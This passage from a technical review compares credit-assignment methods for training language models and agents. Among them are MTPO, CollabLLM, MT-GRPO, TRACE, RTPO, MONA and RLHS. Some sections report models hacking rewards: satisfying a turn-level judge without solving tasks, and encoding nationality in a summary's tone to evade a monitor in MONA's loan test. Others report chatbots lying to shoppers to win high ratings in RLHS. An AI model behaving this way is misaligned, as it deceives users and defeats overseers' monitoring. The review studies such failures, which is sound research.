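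RED also moved the policy further from its starting point early in training. PPO with a terminal reward might have made similar progress with a higher learning rate or a weaker KL penalty, so a fair comparison would tune each method separately and compare policies that had moved equally far. At least one of the alternatives in the Nectar experiments seems to have been badly tuned, since GPT-4 preferred the original model to Li and colleagues' DPO-trained LLaMA3-8B in 83% of comparisons.

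### Whether prefix scores can be trusted

A reward model trained on complete responses learns to produce a score at the end of a text. RED applies the same final layer after "The first king was", although the training data contained no verdicts on text that stops there. The number that comes out could mean several things:

- It could be a forecast of the finished response's score. RED works best in this case, because its potential is then close to the value function.
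- It could rate the text as if the response ended there. A proof by contradiction opens by assuming something false, so its first sentence might get a low score even if the proof is excellent.
- It could be largely arbitrary, because comparisons of complete responses never corrected it.

In the second and third cases, RED's early updates could discourage a good opening.

A related problem arises at the end of the response, because in Li and colleagues' set-up the reward model gives its score at the marker that ends the text. If the score of the unfinished Leopold answer stays at 4 until the marker and then drops to 2, RED assigns the whole loss to the marker and none of it to the false claim about Waterloo. The more of the change in score that occurs at the marker, the closer RED comes to an ordinary terminal reward.

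S2T-RLHF scores the whole response with one word removed, rather than scoring prefixes. Deleting "Allies" from the last sentence gives "He led the at Waterloo", which may score lower because it is ungrammatical, even though the original claim was false. Shapley values require scores for responses with more words missing.

Researchers could test whether the prefix score forecasts the final score by stopping a response partway, having the policy finish it many times, and comparing the average final score with the prefix score. This would show whether RED's potential is useful for training. It wouldn't show whether the credit matches what people liked or disliked, because the reward model would still score the finished responses.

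That requires human judgements of parts of a response. Li and colleagues considered it impractical to label individual tokens, since responses can exceed 1,000 tokens. They instead showed 20 people ten responses each, marked with RED's token rewards, and asked them to judge from only the most important words whether the rewards were reasonable. The participants called 97% of them reasonable. But they saw no alternative split of the same response, and people may accept any split that gives a high reward to a few important-looking words. A blind choice between RED's split, an attention-based one and a shuffled one would have been more informative.

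In a stricter test, people who cannot see the rewards would mark the words or sentences that made a response better or worse. Researchers would then check whether the largest rises and falls in reward occur there more often than they would if the rewards were shuffled. Li and colleagues mention earlier work in which people labelled short segments of text for training, so such data can be collected, though it is expensive. Responses that mix true and false sentences would be the most useful, because a split that only follows the overall verdict would fail on them.

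## Training experiments that divide credit among conversation turns and agent actions

When a model writes a single response, it chooses every token. In a conversation, the user writes part of the trajectory, and an agent's trajectory also contains search results and error messages. Training algorithms exclude this text from the update because the model didn't choose it, but it affects everything that follows. How well a turn works depends partly on luck, since one user may answer the model's question helpfully and another may ignore it.

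A turn can also look worse than it is until the user responds. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, point out that users usually want a direct answer, but that a chatbot without enough information may do better to ask for details. A rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next. The researchers therefore prefer judgments of whole conversations, but such a judgment covers far more text, and when a conversation fails, it counts against the good turns too.

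### A useful question before a failed answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant to remove duplicate customers from a spreadsheet. Each step here is one turn by the assistant:

1. It asks how to recognise a duplicate, and the user replies that two rows with the same email address are the same customer.
2. It opens the file.
3. It notices that some addresses differ only in capital letters and decides to ignore the difference.
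4. It runs a script that deletes both copies of every duplicate.

The user calls the conversation a failure, which scores 0, while a success would score 1. Suppose 40% of conversations that begin with this request succeed. The chance of success rises to 70% once the user has answered the question, stays there when the assistant opens the file, and reaches 80% once the assistant has dealt with the capital letters. The whole-conversation row uses an assumed group average of 0.4 and omits the division by the group's spread.

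| | 1. Asks | 2. Opens file | 3. Handles capitals | 4. Deletes wrong rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success before the turn | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Credit from a whole-conversation score | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Outcome minus the chance before the turn (λ = 1) | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Change in the chance of success (λ = 0) | +0.3 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

Scoring the whole conversation discourages the question as strongly as the mistake. The methods in the last two rows both give each turn its own credit, but the first of them still discourages the question because it relies on the single ending that happened to follow. The method in the last row encourages the question and assigns the loss to the turn that caused it.

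Over many conversations, all three methods give the question the same average score. If the assistant asks it ten times and seven conversations succeed, a whole-conversation score gives it +0.6 seven times and −0.4 three times, which averages +0.3. The whole-conversation score is therefore correct on average but noisy, and the practical issue is how many conversations training needs. The method in the last row needs fewer, but only works if someone can supply the percentages. The experiments below differ mainly in where they get those percentages.

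### Learning from comparisons of whole conversations

Lang and colleagues train on comparisons between two complete conversations that begin with the same prompt. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), uses a preference model to predict how likely the judge is to prefer one finished conversation to another, and searches for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. Because MTPO doesn't convert the comparisons into scores, it allows for a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of scores can represent.

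MTPO values a reply $y_h$, given the conversation $x_h$ before it, by

$$Q(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(x_{\text{end}} \succ \pi) - \alpha \sum_{h' \ge h} \text{KL}_{h'} \,\Big|\, x_h, y_h\Big]$$

The first term is the probability that the finished conversation beats a fresh one written by the same policy $\pi$. The second is the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. A critic learns to predict the value once per turn, and generalised advantage estimation converts its predictions into credit. The percentages in the example would therefore come from a critic trained on whole-conversation verdicts. Lang and colleagues prove that the method converges when the policy is a simple table of states and actions, but their neural-network version drops a term used in the proof.

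No people supplied preferences. In the main experiment, a small language model learned to teach a simulated student without knowing at first how the student preferred to learn, and Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, judged the lessons. The main baseline was single-turn RLHF, in which the judge compared two possible replies at one turn and had to estimate their effect on the rest of the lesson. Lang and colleagues also trained a multi-turn version of RLHF, which fits a Bradley-Terry score to whole conversations. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred the first method's lessons. The MTPO rows use a variant that mixes the policy with the reference model during training.

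| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

(The paper's two figures for one comparison don't add up to 100%, hence the range.)

For a second baseline, Lang and colleagues continued both candidate replies to the end of the lesson and had the judge compare the finished lessons, so each turn's label reflected its consequences. According to a smaller judge model, RLHF on these labels won only 48.5% of comparisons against RLHF on the labels that relied on guesswork, and lost 59.2% against multi-turn RLHF. The researchers suggest that these labels go out of date because they reflect how the old policy would have continued the lesson.

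These results show that the trained models matched Gemini's preferences, which was the stated aim. The methods differ both in what the judge compared and in how the algorithm spread the verdict over the turns, so better credit assignment may not explain all of the gains. In a second task, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. MTPO, trained on preferences that a script derived from the prices, averaged 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning on the prices themselves. Multi-turn RLHF averaged 53.2.

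### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Instead of training a critic, developers can play out what might happen after a reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this with GPT-4o-mini in the role of the user. The simulated user has a goal, such as a particular article to write, and the conversation continues for up to $w$ more turns after the reply. The score of a reply $m_j$ to the history $h_j$ is the average over these continuations:

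$$\text{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(h_j, m_j, \text{future} \mid g)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal. The conversation reward $R^*$ combines a measure of task success, a language model's rating of qualities such as engagement, and a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. In the spreadsheet example, CollabLLM would estimate the 70% directly by simulating several users' answers to the question. Some versions of CollabLLM use DPO on pairs of replies to the same history, so the earlier turns affect both replies equally and cancel out of the comparison.

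Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, on three tasks. Their baselines were the untrained model with and without a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The table gives results for the version trained with online DPO.

| Task and measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a document, similarity to the target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code, tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
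| Solving maths problems, correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is the average relative improvement over the prompted model. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points.

Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of credit in a further test on document editing, which compared their reward with one that had the same components but no simulated future turns ($w = 0$). Simulating one to three turns ahead led to documents closer to the target, shorter conversations and higher interactivity ratings. The researchers consider two turns the best compromise between performance and cost.

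One of their cases resembles the spreadsheet example. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gave code immediately but made assumptions about what to remove from the text, and the other asked about the user's requirements. A language model rating immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, since the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. The question scored much higher than the code when the replies were judged by simulated continuations of the conversation.

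Rewarding a model for useful questions can also make it ask unnecessary ones. In a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the model before this training. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of the three models over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. Ratings collected every three turns rose during conversations with CollabLLM, while ratings for the untrained model fell between turns 6 and 9. Some users still complained, including one who said the assistant asked for information they had already given.

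The study is good evidence that training with a simulated user can help real users. But it didn't include the model trained without simulated futures, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from simulating futures and how much from rewarding engagement and brevity.

### Adding a reward for each turn

Agents usually get their final reward from an automatic check, such as whether an answer matches the correct one. The same check can sometimes judge earlier turns, for example by looking for the correct answer in the search results. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, use such signals in MT-GRPO, a multi-turn version of GRPO. For turn $k$ of $K$, the advantage is

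$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{l-k} A^I_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^O$$

$A^O$ compares the final outcome with the outcomes of the rest of the group, and $A^I_l$ compares the reward at turn $l$ with the rewards for other actions from the same state. The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of later results. Suppose an agent makes a good search, with an intermediate advantage of +1, and then gives a wrong answer, with an outcome advantage of −1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the search gets $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ and the answer gets −1. With $\alpha = 1$, the search gets 0.

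In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model could search Wikipedia once and then had to answer a trivia question. Training with GRPO on the outcome alone left the model with no correct answers and no successful searches. When Wei and colleagues added the intermediate rewards to the final one and gave every token the same advantage, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly. With MT-GRPO, which assigns credit to the two turns separately, it answered 50.1% correctly.

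The searches improved only slightly, from 74% of the maximum reward for finding the answer with the merged score to 79% with MT-GRPO. The larger gain probably came from the second turn. The merged score can give too much credit to a wrong answer that follows a lucky search, while MT-GRPO scores the answer only by the outcome.

MT-GRPO is impractical for long tasks because it tries $G$ actions at every turn before the last, so a task with $K$ turns requires $G^{K-1}$ runs. With $G = 8$, four turns require 512 runs and ten turns require about 134 million. All runs in a group must also have the same number of turns.

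PPO avoids this problem because its critic provides a baseline for every state. Wei and colleagues gave PPO turn rewards from a language model that could see the correct answer. Across seven question-answering datasets, this version averaged 44.7% correct, compared with 43.2% for PPO with only the final reward. The gap was wider in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one wrong push can make success impossible. PPO solved 65.6% of puzzles with separate turn rewards and 50.8% when the same kinds of reward arrived together at the end. Moving reward between turns doesn't change the true advantages, so this gain must come from less noisy or faster learning.

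Turn rewards lowered performance when training treated each turn as an independent task. Models trained this way averaged only 29.3% on the question-answering datasets. Wei and colleagues report that these models often earned high intermediate rewards but failed at the final answer, so they had learned to satisfy the turn-level judge without solving the problem.

### Measuring progress towards a known answer

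Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, derive turn credit without a separate judge or a trained critic. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads the transcript, and the algorithm records how probable that model finds the correct answer. Let $d_k$ be the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ tool calls, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

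$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves this gap gets about +0.69, one that reveals nothing gets 0, and one that makes the answer less predictable gets a negative value. The credits add up to $\log(d_0/d_T)$ over $T$ calls, so an agent can't raise the total by repeating searches. A search may produce only a link to the page that contains the answer, so TRACE also averages in the credit of the next two calls, with decreasing weights. It then adds this turn credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

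On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches through a fixed collection of documents, TRACE raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 7.2% to 35.6%, compared with 30.0% for GRPO. It raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4% to 42.6%, compared with 36.4% for GRPO and 39.7% for GSPO, another algorithm that uses only the outcome. TRACE also beat both on average across four benchmarks, three of which used the open web. All the methods used the same models, data and final reward, so these are fairly direct tests of credit assignment, though Tao and colleagues warn that they ran each controlled ablation only once.

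In effect, TRACE uses the $\lambda = 0$ row of the spreadsheet table, with a frozen model's estimates in place of the true chance of success. If those estimates are wrong, collecting more runs won't correct them. In the paper's ablations, giving the extra signal too much weight reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's score to 31.1%, and looking too far ahead reduced it to 28.9%, below GRPO.

The turn weight also determines whether training reinforces a useful search in a failed run. If three of eight runs succeed, GRPO gives each failed run an advantage of −0.77. Ignoring the look-ahead, a search that halves the gap then gets −0.64 with a turn weight of 0.2, but +1.30 with a weight of 3. Tao and colleagues give 0.2 as their standard setting, yet a weight of 3 produced the same best score of 35.6% in their comparison of weights, so it is unclear how often TRACE rewards good turns in failed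 runs.

### Runs that reached different states

GRPO compares complete runs, which may have little in common by the third turn. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, separate what a run's score contains from the point of view of one turn:

$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{R - Q(S_k, a_k)}_{\text{later luck}} + \underbrace{A(S_k, a_k)}_{\text{the turn's own advantage}} + \underbrace{V(S_k) - \mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{effect of earlier turns}}$$

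For the third turn of the spreadsheet example, this gives $-0.4 = -0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3$. The turn helped (+0.1), but the later failure (−0.8) outweighs it. The +0.3 comes from the earlier question, which put this conversation in a better position than the average one. A comparison with runs without that question would attribute that difference to the third turn.

RTPO addresses this by returning to the state before a turn, generating several alternative actions, running each to the end, and comparing each result with the average result. All the alternatives start from the same state, so the last term disappears. RTPO trains the final turn first and works backwards, so when early actions are evaluated, an already improved policy completes the task. The credit still depends on luck in later turns, as in the $\lambda = 1$ row of the table.

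The paper calls the effect of earlier turns a bias, and it does bias the estimated advantage of a single turn. But the effect depends only on what came before the turn, as a shaping potential does, so with fresh data and no clipping it adds noise to the training update without changing its average. That noise may take a long time to average out, because a long-running agent rarely reaches exactly the same state twice.

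The paper reports that RTPO improved results by 21.50% over algorithms that give one score to a whole run and by 10.76% over other turn-level algorithms. RTPO also trains on the same shortened transcripts the agent saw and makes less use of runs from outdated policies, so we can't tell from the overall gains how much fairer comparisons contributed.

### Routine turns

The second turn in the spreadsheet example had no effect on the chance of success, and the assistant could have opened the file in several equally good ways. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) call a situation routine if every action the policy might take there leads to the same distribution of final rewards. An exact critic always gives such turns zero credit, whereas a whole-run score gives them the run's full advantage, which is positive after a success and negative after a failure. These credits average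 to zero but add noise to every update.

The cost depends on the *decision density* $\rho$, the fraction of turns at which the choice of action matters. Pernot and Retault measure training efficiency by the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average update divided by its random variation. If the number of important turns stays fixed while routine ones are added, turn-level credit has an advantage that grows as

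$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{run}}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

For example, if a task has four important turns, going from 16 turns to 64 doubles this ratio. Training on whole-run scores would then need roughly four times as many runs to compensate. A long task in which every turn matters doesn't have this problem, so length alone is a poor guide to when turn-level credit is worth using.

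Pernot and Retault tested the formula in a toy environment where they could set $\rho$ exactly, and it explained 99.9% of the variation in the ratio over a fifty-fold range. This confirms the derivation but doesn't show how many turns are routine in real tasks. The formula also gives only an upper limit, because routine turns add little noise if the policy has become nearly deterministic on them. The advantage stops growing once the variance of the critic's errors reaches the decision density. Tasks with few important turns therefore have the most to gain from turn-level credit but also need the most accurate critic.

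### Replacing the automatic check with a person

None of these experiments trained a model on human verdicts. The arguments of RTPO and of Pernot and Retault apply most easily to human feedback, since they need only a final score from any source. A person's inconsistency would add to the noise in both. People may also care about turns that a checker ignores. An agent that asks the same question twice can still pass the final test, but its user may give it a lower score, so fewer turns are routine when a person judges.

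RTPO's comparisons are harder to reproduce with people than its argument is to apply to them. A developer can restore a software environment and try another action, and Zhang's survey found that a step's credit can be measured without bias when this is possible. A user who has already answered a question can't forget it and answer a different one from the same starting point. CollabLLM avoids this problem by simulating the user, and its study with real people suggests that the simulation is good enough for help with writing. It may be less reliable where users differ more or reveal less about what they want.

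MT-GRPO's results and TRACE's depend much more on having a correct answer, which both experiments used to score intermediate turns. TRACE also needs that answer to be short enough for a model's probability of it to be meaningful. Advice about a career or a relationship has no such answer. A developer could instead use a reward model to score the unfinished conversation, but this has the same weakness as RED's scores for unfinished text. Wei and colleagues' independent turns failed even though their turn-level judge could see the right answer, which suggests that scoring turns without one could also fail.

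Turn-level credit also can't correct human judgments that undervalue the early turns. Some of the rating studies suggest that people may judge a conversation mainly by how it ended. If they do, a critic trained on their judgments will learn to assign little value to a good opening question beyond its effect on the ending.

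## Training experiments that change when people judge

Suppose the user of the spreadsheet assistant doesn't notice that the script deleted both copies of every duplicate. The assistant reports success, the user rates the conversation highly, and a week later some customers don't get their invoices. No method of dividing that rating among the assistant's steps would make it correct. The developers could instead ask for the judgement at a different time.

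| When the person judges | What the person can see | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At each step | The work so far | A sensible-looking step may lead nowhere |
| At the end of the response | The whole response, but not its consequences | A confident false report may earn a high rating |
| After the consequences | The response and its result | The result may be due to luck, or may look better than it is |

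### Human labels on reasoning steps

The best-known experiments with step judgements concern mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school problems. Annotators compared a model's complete solution with a correct one and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers counted all steps before it as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

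They trained a process reward model on these labels and an outcome reward model on final answers alone. For each test problem, the language model wrote 96 solutions and a reward model helped choose one. The last column of the table shows how often a solution with the right answer contained a reasoning mistake.

| Training of the language model | Reward model that chooses | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
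|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Outcome | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of written solutions | Process | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from the outcome model | Outcome | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from the process model | Process | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Faulty reasoning fell most with imitation of human solutions, not with human judgements of steps. Replacing the outcome model with the process model made little difference, less than the disagreement between raters. For example, the 4.4% rate of faulty reasoning would be 0.6% if both raters had to find a mistake and 8.3% if only one did.

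One reason may be that the outcome model had already learned much of the information in the step labels. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels used to train it, although Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their dataset. This agreement fits the theoretical result that labels for each step aren't always necessary. The process model also started as a copy of the outcome model, so the two weren't independent sources of information.

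*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used far more labels and harder problems. Its dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The researchers mostly chose solutions to label that had wrong answers but high ratings from their current reward model, since labels on these reveal most about its errors.

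The resulting process reward model, built on GPT-4, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using labels from the large process model. Training on step labels gave better results than training on outcome labels at every amount of data they tried.

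They attribute this to easier credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that an attempt failed adds little, while a step label shows where it went wrong. But they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the language model, so their results don't show how step labels affect a policy.

These experiments also changed what people judged more than when they judged it. Uesato and colleagues' annotators saw the complete solution alongside a correct one. Lightman and colleagues' labellers knew the correct final answer. They judged alternative next steps while the solution was still being written only in an early phase, which produced about 5% of the labels. The solution then continued from a step they had approved. Judging steps as they came had a weakness, because solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral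 steps that were each reasonable but made little progress.

Annotators for *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark for models that use several tools, judged each step as the model took it. They marked steps correct or incorrect and rewrote the incorrect ones before the model continued. This keeps an early mistake from spoiling the rest of the run, but nobody finds out what the original step would have led to.

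### Step supervision without human labellers

Step supervision is still used, but people now write few of the labels. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), later methods such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM score a step by the answers that sampled continuations reach. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from software that checks formal proofs. *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns models that search for documents before answering, uses labels written by another language model. When the researchers labelled 50 runs themselves, they agreed with that model on 84% of the steps.

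Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 showed that rewarding only the final answer can produce long and effective chains of reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that process reward models are more reliable than outcome reward models, but that a policy can learn to exploit a learned judge of steps just as it can exploit a learned judge of answers. The paper adds that an agent's action, unlike a line of algebra, is rarely plainly right or wrong, so its value has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. Of the 42 methods that Zhang audited in full, 32 explicitly address the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps.

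Changing the source of the labels also changes when a step is judged. A person who approves a line of algebra judges it before anything follows from it, while a score from sampled continuations comes later because it depends on how they turn out.

### Rewarding a step by an overseer's forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that for some future systems this is a step in the wrong direction. They are concerned with *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high reward for behaviour its developers wouldn't want, through two or more steps that achieve nothing separately. Step labels don't prevent it if the training algorithm still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises

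$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the sum and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's consequences.

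In the spreadsheet example, an overseer who reads the question about duplicates might give it +0.3 because the answer is likely to help. That score stays the same whatever the script later deletes. The critic in the earlier example gave the question the same credit, but it had learned to do so from the results of many conversations. It would therefore also learn to credit a trick that raised the final score in a way nobody understood, while the overseer credits only what they can see a reason for.

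Uesato and colleagues had already trained one model in a similar way. It generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one that the process reward model scored highest, and continued from there, so later scores never affected the choice of earlier steps.

### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial tasks. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model summarises a loan application and then, seeing only its own summary, accepts or rejects the loan. The decision earns +1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 if it doesn't. A second model reads the summary and penalises any mention or hint of the applicant's nationality.

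The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the label perfectly. They labelled every Welsh applicant "accept" and every English one "reject". Whether income exceeds expenses predicts the label only 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

while one that smuggles nationality into the summary could approach 1. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a coded summary earns credit for the better decision that follows, worth up to 0.6 here. Under MONA it earns nothing extra, because the decision's reward never reaches it.

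The agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although the monitor rarely penalised either. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed the same. The ordinary agent had learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances fairly neutrally, but described identical finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English.

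Both agents trained with the same rewards, so this is good evidence that cutting off later rewards prevents the coded summary. It is poor evidence about the overseer's forecasts, because the only approval was the penalty for mentioning nationality, which came from a model rather than a person. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the results were much the same.

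### What MONA costs in capability

In the loan task, MONA kept the agent from earning reward that nobody wanted it to have, but it would also block useful reward. If an honest but subtle detail in an application predicted repayment, the agent would have no incentive to include it in the summary unless the overseer knew that it mattered. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder. An overseer would not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it.

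The agent can do better than its overseer because recognising a good next step is often easier than finding one, but only in ways the overseer can recognise one step at a time. The researchers prove that if approval equals the value of continuing as an expert would, an agent that optimises approval perfectly does at least as well as the expert.

A second task shows what happens when forecasts are poor. An agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole, but it can earn more by blocking a camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. With accurate approval, MONA learned the intended behaviour. As the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to take more of its own future rewards into account to solve the task, which also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate planning horizon gave good performance without blocking the camera.

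Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people might be unable to check. They did not recommend it for the less capable systems of early 2025.

### Judging advice by its consequences

The opposite remedy is to let people see the consequences before they judge. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that the value of advice depends on what happens when someone follows it. A person who rates advice immediately has to predict the outcome, and the advice itself influences that prediction.

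Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation and $s$ the true state of the world, such as what a television can actually do. Let $EU(s, z)$ be the total reward the user can expect from then on, given that $z$ determines what they buy. The *foresight value* averages this over what the user believes:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

The *hindsight value* averages it over the beliefs $P_W$ of a separate world model, which here means a language model that predicts what will happen:

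$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Suppose a customer must have a television with 8K resolution, and the shop's chatbot falsely says that a cheap one has it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving the shop 0. If the chatbot leaves the customer 90% sure that the television is 8K, the foresight value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. According to the product data, the television isn't 8K, so a world model that relies on this data gives a hindsight value of −1. If the chatbot had been honest, the customer would have left, which is worth 0. Immediate feedback therefore scores the lie 0.8 higher than the truth, while hindsight feedback scores it 1 lower.

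*Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS) applies this by simulating the purchase and its result before asking for a judgement. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation needn't be accurate. As long as the world model that runs it doesn't take the conversation as input, the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by talking the product up. The chatbot can still exploit other errors, for example by steering customers to a brand that the world model wrongly treats as reliable, which would raise its score.

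They also prove that the judge's preferences approach the ideal ones as the judge sees further ahead. After $N$ steps of consequences, the missing part of the difference between two outcomes is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 99 for no steps, about 36 for 100 steps and about 0.65 for 500. A short simulation may therefore miss most of the effects of advice if they arrive slowly.

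### Training on simulated customers

Liang and colleagues built three tasks in which a chatbot advises on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each case has three options, each with eight features and a price. The chatbot sees all the features, while the user knows only what the chatbot says and, in some cases, the prices.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from 2024, simulated the user, predicted the outcomes and acted as judge, so no person labelled the training data. It compared the service of two chatbots either straight after choosing an option or after being shown how the choice turned out. In the usual version of the later comparison, *partial hindsight*, it was shown only the outcome of the option it had chosen. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons per task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.

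They then trained two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with both PPO and DPO. Each judgement still covered a whole conversation, and neither algorithm changed how it was divided among the tokens, so any difference comes from what the judge knew.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1. *True utility* is −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature and 0 if the user buys nothing. For a suitable purchase, true utility is the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid.

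| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Chatbots trained on immediate feedback got almost perfect ratings, but their customers would have been better off leaving the shop. PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new answers and so has more chances to produce claims that the reward model overrates. Hindsight feedback made true utility positive, but at 0.18 it was still far from the maximum of 1.

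The last row shows how much the result depends on the world model. Using the much smaller Llama-2-7B to simulate outcomes lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12. But outcomes in this task are easy to simulate, since they are mostly a matter of whether a product has a feature that the data already list. Predicting how a career change will turn out is far harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulation.

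Training on the shopping task also affected other behaviour. Across tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B averaged 44% before this training, 43% after training with immediate feedback and 50% after training with hindsight feedback.

Partial hindsight covers only the option chosen, so it can expose a false claim about that option but not an omission about the others. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which option A had for $950 and option B for $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only A had them, so the customer bought A. The purchase was suitable, and nothing in the outcome revealed that the cheaper option also had adjustable racks.

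### The study with 200 people

To test whether the results held for real people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online. Each worked through one of ten shopping scenarios with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or the price, and they read answers the model had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

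| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (share of buyers who returned the item) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People couldn't tell the two chatbots apart when they first rated them. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility. A developer who collected only first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

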